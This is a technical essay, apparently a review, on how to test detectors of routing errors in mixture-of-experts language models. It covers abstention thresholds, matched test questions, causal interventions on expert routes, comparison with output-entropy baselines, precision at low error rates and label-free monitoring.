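If a wrong medical answer carries a loss of 100 and a referral a loss of 5, the system should abstain once the probability of error exceeds 5%. For a creative tool where the losses are 2 and 1, the threshold is 50%. The rule needs a reliable estimate of the probability of error, which a high AUROC alone doesn't provide.

This supports Mars's advice to abstain readily in medical, legal and financial uses. It is less convincing for the confident mistakes that motivate his proposal. If the router's signals look normal for these mistakes, stricter thresholds will mostly remove ambiguous answers and leave the dangerous ones. High-stakes systems therefore need a check that doesn't rely only on those signals, such as Mars's meta-expert with its own encoder. Abstention can also be harmful when the user needs an answer urgently and has no alternative.

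In *Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Saliencro and colleagues note that abstention can shift work to people or larger models, and they want developers to report this added work. A reviewer can correct both types of failure, but only with the right knowledge. Mars argues that people who know only one of the two fields involved may not notice a misapplied explanation. For example, a network engineer could find nothing wrong with an answer about server load without seeing from the conversation that the question was about fishing. Reviewers should therefore see the original context and why the signal fired. It may also help them to answer the question themselves before reading the model's answer.

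For creative tools, Mars prefers that the model express uncertainty rather than abstain, because users can still work with a tentative answer. This is reasonable when errors do little harm and are easy to notice. For real-time systems, he recommends a small meta-expert or a correction to the model's confidence, and accepts that more errors will get through.

The response must suit the quality of the signal and the time and computation available. Gu's results suggest that a small router margin alone doesn't justify changing a route, though it might be good enough to select answers for a slower check. One such check, swapping one expert in each layer in turn, takes about 24 forward passes per token in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so running it on even 5% of tokens would more than double the computation. A classifier that processes the question once would be more practical for a real-time system, although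 nobody has yet shown that it detects Mars's boundary errors.

Mars also suggests comparing these safeguards in live systems by measuring user engagement, error rates and task success. Engagement is a poor measure here because, as he argues elsewhere, people reward fluent, authoritative answers even when the reasoning is wrong. A system that abstained correctly could therefore lose users to one that answered confidently but incorrectly.

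## Testing a detector

A proper test of a detector has four steps: preparing questions with known answers, checking that routing caused the errors, comparing the detector with ones that use less compute, and measuring how many errors remain in the answers the system still gives.

### Building the test questions

Mars lists "risk", "transmission", "network" and "optimization" as words that several fields use differently. In epidemiology, transmission involves biological pathways and population mixing, while in finance it involves the flow of information and contagion through the financial system. A tester can ask the same question after a passage from each field, then reword the question without the shared terms.

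| Passage before the question | Shared vocabulary | Specific vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Trawlers | How does the net handle sudden increases in load? | How does the trawl cope when the catch suddenly gets heavier? |
| Servers | How does the net handle sudden increases in load? | How do the servers cope when traffic suddenly rises? |

If the model answers the trawl question correctly but fails when the question says "net", it has the knowledge and the wording caused the error. If it gets both wrong, it may lack the knowledge. The server row shows whether the shared wording also causes errors in the field the model most likely associates with it.

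The labels should come from people who know both fields, because others may miss a plausible misapplication. They should also decide which questions are boundary cases before seeing any model's answers, because an obvious mistake in an answer could make its question look like a boundary case.

Small labelling errors matter when misrouting is rare. If 200 of 10,000 inputs are misrouted, an evaluator who wrongly labels 1% of the others as misrouted adds 98 false cases to the 200 real ones. This is a reason to be cautious about automatic labels, such as those from InnerExpert's language-model judge.

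A detector should be tested on whole domains that were left out of its training data. Fonseca and colleagues kept both answers to each question on the same side of their split between training and validation data. This stops a detector from benefiting by recognising a question, but it could still benefit by recognising the topic. More than one domain should be held out, because Li's best variance signal detected medical questions much better than school science questions.

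Holding out a domain can be impossible if nobody plans for it. Song, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled the images for *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* from public collections that each covered particular organs, so leaving out a collection would have removed entire classes from training. They did keep separate sets of images for training, choosing a version of the model, calibrating its confidence and final testing. A detector's alarm threshold should likewise be set using data that the final test doesn't use.

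### Checking that the route caused the error

An unusual route and a wrong answer can occur together without one causing the other. Three audits from 2026 show that routing statistics can be poor predictors of an intervention's effect.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) examined the common practice of shrinking mixture-of-experts models by ranking experts on routing statistics and removing the lowest-ranked. They tested four statistics on OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE: how often the router selects an expert, its average weight when selected, and the average size and variability of its activations. At each of 200 tokens per test, they separately removed the active experts with the highest and lowest values and measured the rise in loss each time. If a statistic indicates importance, removing the higher-ranked expert should raise the loss more.

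None of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic showed this reliably. The average difference in damage was always less than 0.23 standard deviations. Engmann and colleagues then ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them on the particular token. This ranking predicted the damage in one of 15 tests, in OLMoE's last layer, with an effect of 0.231 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.37). They argue that this result shows the method could detect a real effect.

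The contrast is less clear than they suggest. One of the 60 results was nearly as large, at 0.222 (interval 0.08 to 0.36), for the variability of activations in Qwen's last layer. They dismissed it because its p-value on a second statistical test, 0.036, missed the threshold after correction for multiple tests. The successful OLMoE result also missed its corrected threshold on that test, with a p-value of 0.019 against a threshold of 0.01. The audit therefore rules out only strong relationships.

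A further experiment explains why the ranking matters so little. In the tested OLMoE layers from the first to the tenth, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the next token by about 8%. In the last layer, the average rise was 0.431 nats. The median rise there was below 0.02 nats, but the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats on 5% of tokens. A poor route in a single early layer may therefore do little harm on most tokens, and an average can hide serious harm to a few. The experiment doesn't show whether different experts would have done better, because it removed experts without substituting others.

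A single expert can matter more in other designs. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's small model, removing the expert with the largest effect they report lowered the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This shows that the expert influences the prediction, but not whether the route was right, because "brain" was only one of many acceptable continuations.

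#### Changed routes and changed behaviour

Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Routing Divergence Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Influence in Same-Weight MoE Self-Distillation*, measured how much a changed route affects a model. They ran each model twice on the same question, once with a worked example in the prompt and once without. The example changes both the hidden states and the routes. If $g_j$ is the weight of expert $j$, $E_j$ its output function and $x$ the hidden state, with primes marking the run that includes the example, the layer's output changes by $A + B$, where

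$$A = \sum_j (g'_j - g_j)\,E_j(x), \qquad B = \sum_j g'_j\,\big(E_j(x') - E_j(x)\big)$$

$A$ is the effect of changing the weights while the hidden state stays the same, and $B$ is the effect of changing the hidden state under the new weights. Suppose two experts have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and outputs of 1 and 3 without the example. With it, their weights are 0.4 and 0.6 and their outputs are 2 and 5. The layer's output rises by 2.2, from 1.6 to 3.8. The change in routing ($A$) contributes 0.6 and the change in the hidden state ($B$) contributes 1.6.

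Across seven models and two sets of questions, the length of $A$ was 8.5% to 13.9% of the length of the layer's output, but only 1.9% to 6.1% of the length of the residual stream. Qwen3-30B-A3B had one of the largest routing effects relative to its layer outputs but the smallest relative to the stream, because its layers add relatively little to the stream. A monitor that only counted changed experts would miss this difference. It would also give misleading results for a model assembled from four similar dense models, in which ordinary changes in the weights altered the layer's output by only about 1%.

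Caruzzo and colleagues then added the recorded $A$ to three models at every expert layer. This changed the most likely next token in 3.1% to 4.0% of cases, less than half as often as including the example did. Random vectors of the same length caused 58% to 74% as many changes, so much of the effect came from the size of the disturbance rather than the particular route. $B$ was much more specific, with at least 5.6 times the effect of random vectors of its own length. These results concern one kind of change, and there may be a better route that the example didn't produce. But they show that any test of a route needs to include a random disturbance of equal size for comparison.

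#### A gate with almost no influence

The ultrasound classifier that Song and colleagues audited has a safeguard close to the one Mars wants. The classifier has four experts and a shared path that processes every image. A gate combines the router's confidence with two estimates of uncertainty, and it shifts weight from the experts to the shared path when these measures indicate doubt.

The researchers took three trained versions of the classifier and forced the gate to use only the experts or only the shared path. The two paths predicted different classes for only 1.0% of images. Macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes, was 0.788 with only the experts, 0.786 with only the shared path and 0.787 with the gate working normally. A gate can't correct many errors if both paths make nearly the same predictions, however well it measures uncertainty.

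#### An intervention for the fishing question

Suppose a model answers the fishing question wrongly, but answers it correctly when the prompt adds "Here, 'net' means a fishing net." The question is worded the same in both prompts, so a tester can copy the routes for its words from the successful run into the failed one. Each intervention below tests a different explanation.

| What the tester inserts into the failed run | What a corrected answer would suggest |
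|---|---|
| Routes from the successful run | Routing contributed to the error |
| Random routes that change the layer outputs by the same amount | Any disturbance of this size can correct it |
| Routes from an unrelated question that the model answered correctly | The benefit isn't specific to this question |
| Hidden states from the successful run | The necessary information was in the hidden states |

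The case for misrouting is strongest if the first intervention corrects many more answers than the second and third. If only the fourth works, the model probably misread the question before routing could make a difference. The tester should sample several answers under each condition, because a model can get a question right by luck. The procedure fixes the replacement route before anyone sees the new answer, so no one can pick the best route in hindsight.

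The intervention itself needs a test on a case where the cause is known. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) offers a suitable task, in which a model must infer a hidden cause from one vector to predict a second vector that shares it. In two designs, the selected experts carried about 3 nats of information about the cause, enough to distinguish about 20 equally likely causes. But removing one expert affected fewer causes in one design than in the other, so similar routing statistics can accompany different causal effects. A tester could deliberately misroute some inputs in such a model and check whether the intervention finds them.

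### Comparing with cheaper detectors

A routing signal can contain real information that is already available in the model's output. *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) demonstrates this in models that route among the outputs of earlier layers instead of among experts. A classifier that used routing entropy predicted errors better than the same classifier with the entropy values shuffled between examples. But across 24 paired runs, it did worse than a predictor that used only the model's confidence. Beating shuffled data therefore shows that a signal contains some information, but not that it is useful.

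Output entropy should therefore be the first comparison for any routing detector. Another is a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state entering the router. Because the router scores are $s = Wx + b$, any weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of the components of $x$:

$$a \cdot s = (W^\top a)\cdot x + a \cdot b$$

A linear probe on the hidden state can therefore represent every linear detector based on that layer's router scores, and many others. Router scores may still be more practical, because fitting a detector to 128 scores takes fewer labelled examples than fitting one to 2,048 hidden-state values. The comparison should use the same examples for both and show how performance changes with the number of examples.

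InnerExpert's published results do not include the remaining comparison, between the full detector and a version trained without its routing signals. Both versions should use the same classifier, training data and tuning.

Tuning two models in the same way can reverse which one scores better. On one of Song and colleagues' datasets, the full ultrasound classifier had an average gap of 5.1 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 7.8 for a plain network of nearly the same size. After the researchers rescaled each model's confidence with one number fitted on separate data, the gap was 3.9 for the full classifier and 3.1 for the plain network. On the other dataset, the plain network had the smaller gap before and after rescaling.

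They also deleted the gate, the shared path and two related components, then retrained the classifier with ten different random seeds. Macro-F1 fell by 0.0055, with a 90% interval from a fall of 0.0145 to a rise of 0.0036. They had decided in advance to tolerate a fall of up to 0.01, and the interval extended beyond that, so they called the result inconclusive. It doesn't show that the components help or that removing them is harmless. Anyone testing a detector should also set a margin in advance, such as a minimum gain of 0.02 in AUROC over output entropy.

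A test may also find no gain because it is too insensitive. *Auditing Routing Entropy* checked this by adding effects of known size to simulated labels. When the effect was worth 0.010 nats per example, the entropy classifier recovered between a quarter and three fifths of the available gain. Researchers who find no gain should report how large an effect would have to be for their test to detect it.

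### False alarms and the errors that remain

Suppose 2% of 10,000 inputs are misrouted, and a detector catches 80% of them while falsely flagging 10% of the rest. It raises 160 true alarms and 980 false ones, so its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 14%. The table shows how precision changes with the rate of misrouting.

| Share misrouted | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Misrouted among unflagged inputs |
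|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% | 18% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 2% | 160 | 980 | 14% | 0.45% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 998 | 1.6% | 0.04% |

A test set made of matched pairs might be half boundary cases, so a precision of 89% there could fall to 14% in use. The pairs are still good for measuring how many misrouted inputs the detector catches. The false-alarm rate and the frequency of misrouting should come from ordinary inputs.

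These figures are also optimistic. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUROC of about 0.93 to catch 80% at a 10% false-alarm rate. At an AUROC of 0.75, roughly what InnerExpert achieved for hallucinated tokens, it would catch only 37% at the same false-alarm rate, with 7% precision.

A detector with low precision can still be useful. If the system withholds all 1,140 flagged answers in the 2% case, it still answers 88.6% of inputs, and the share of misrouted inputs among those falls from 2% to 0.45%. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to withhold answers to 980 well-routed inputs.

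The benefit looks smaller when other errors are counted. Suppose every misrouted input produces a wrong answer, and another 8% of inputs produce wrong answers for unrelated reasons. If the detector flags only 10% of that second group, matching its false-alarm rate, the error rate among answered inputs falls from 10% to 8.6%. Output entropy might catch fewer misrouted inputs but more of the other errors, leaving users with fewer wrong answers.

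Pavlitska and colleagues separately measured the share of accurate predictions among those the system treats as certain and the share of inaccurate predictions it marks as uncertain. A system that is right 98% of the time scores 98% on the first measure even if it never marks a prediction as uncertain, so the first measure means little without the second.

Both measures depend on the alarm threshold. A risk–coverage curve covers all thresholds by plotting the error rate among answered inputs against the share of inputs answered. Suppose a detector ranks five answers from least to most doubtful, and they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. If the system gives only the first answer, then the first two, and so on up to all five, its error rates are 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40%, an average of 20%. Placing both wrong answers last would lower the average to 13%. The average summarises how well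 the detector orders the answers, but for an operator who must answer 90% of questions, the error rate at that point on the curve is more relevant.

Song and colleagues' results show why this curve should be supplemented with a separate test on unfamiliar inputs. When they ranked predictions by confidence, the plain network had a lower average error along the curve than the full classifier on both datasets (0.051 against 0.083 and 0.003 against 0.013). But the full classifier was better at separating familiar images from fetal scans, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.936. For lung scans, the plain network had the higher average AUROC, 0.933 against 0.920. A detector that is better at finding errors on familiar inputs may therefore be worse at finding coverage gaps, and the result for one kind of gap may not hold for another.

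### Mars's three predictions

Mars predicts that disagreement among experts will be higher for inputs that people judge to be closer to a boundary. A tester can check this directly with matched pairs by counting how often disagreement is higher for the version with shared vocabulary. With 200 pairs, chance alone would usually give between 43% and 57%. If the tester decides in advance that a useful signal must be higher in at least 60% of pairs, a result of 50% would refute the prediction at that strength, because its interval excludes 60%. A result of 55% would be inconclusive, because its interval runs from 48% to 62%.

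Even a clear success would not show that disagreement detects errors, because the model may answer many boundary questions correctly, and alarms on those would be false. The tester should therefore also compare disagreement between right and wrong answers to boundary questions.

His next prediction is that on labelled boundary cases, the answers a multi-expert system gives will be much more accurate than those from a single-expert system. This is too easy to satisfy, because the multi-expert system may decline hard questions while the single-expert system answers everything. Suppose the single-expert system gets 60 of 100 questions right, while the multi-expert system declines 40 and gets 42 of the other 60 right, which is 70%. If the single-expert system also declined the 40 questions with the highest output entropy and got 45 of the remaining 60 right, it would reach 75%. Disagreement among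 experts would then have no advantage over output entropy, which takes less compute. The prediction fails if the multi-expert system is no more accurate than this baseline when both answer the same share of questions.

Accuracy could also improve only on ambiguous questions, with no fewer of the confident mistakes that motivate Mars's proposal. Results for inputs with a large router margin should therefore be reported separately. If disagreement doesn't reduce errors on those inputs, the proposal has failed on its main case, even if overall accuracy improves.

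Mars also predicts that coverage will fall as abstention on ambiguous inputs rises. This is almost true by definition, because coverage is the share of inputs on which the system doesn't abstain. On a fixed set of inputs, the prediction could fail only if the system abstained less often on the unambiguous ones. A more informative prediction is that the system will abstain more often when a question uses the shared vocabulary than when it is reworded. Equal abstention rates would refute this, because they would mean the system was declining questions regardless of the ambiguity.

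### Monitoring without labels

Mars proposes using unlabelled measures such as disagreement rates to adjust alarm thresholds in live systems, but these rates don't reveal how much misrouting there is. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are misrouted, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the overall alarm rate is

$$a = \pi t + (1 - \pi) f$$

In the 2% example, $a$ is 11.4%. If it rises to 14.9%, misrouting may have increased from 2% to 7%, or misrouting may be unchanged while the false-alarm rate has risen from 10% to 13.6%, perhaps because users have started asking about a new subject. The threshold would need to move in opposite directions in these two cases, and we can't tell them apart from the alarm rate.

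A stable alarm rate does not rule out an increase in misrouting. If misrouting doubles to 4% but the detector now catches only 45% of it, the alarm rate is still 11.4%. This could happen if the new errors are mostly confident ones.

If labelled data have established $t$ and $f$, and neither has changed since, an operator can calculate the share of misrouted inputs as $(a - f)/(t - f)$. Checking whether $t$ or $f$ has changed requires new labels, and a sudden rise in alarms is a good reason to collect them.

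The new labels must include inputs that the detector didn't flag. Mars suggests judging a meta-expert by how many of its flagged cases evaluators confirm as boundary violations, which measures precision but can't reveal misses. In the 2% example, the 40 misses are among 8,860 unflagged inputs, so a random sample of 500 would contain about two. Estimating the miss rate in use would take several thousand labels from people who know both fields.
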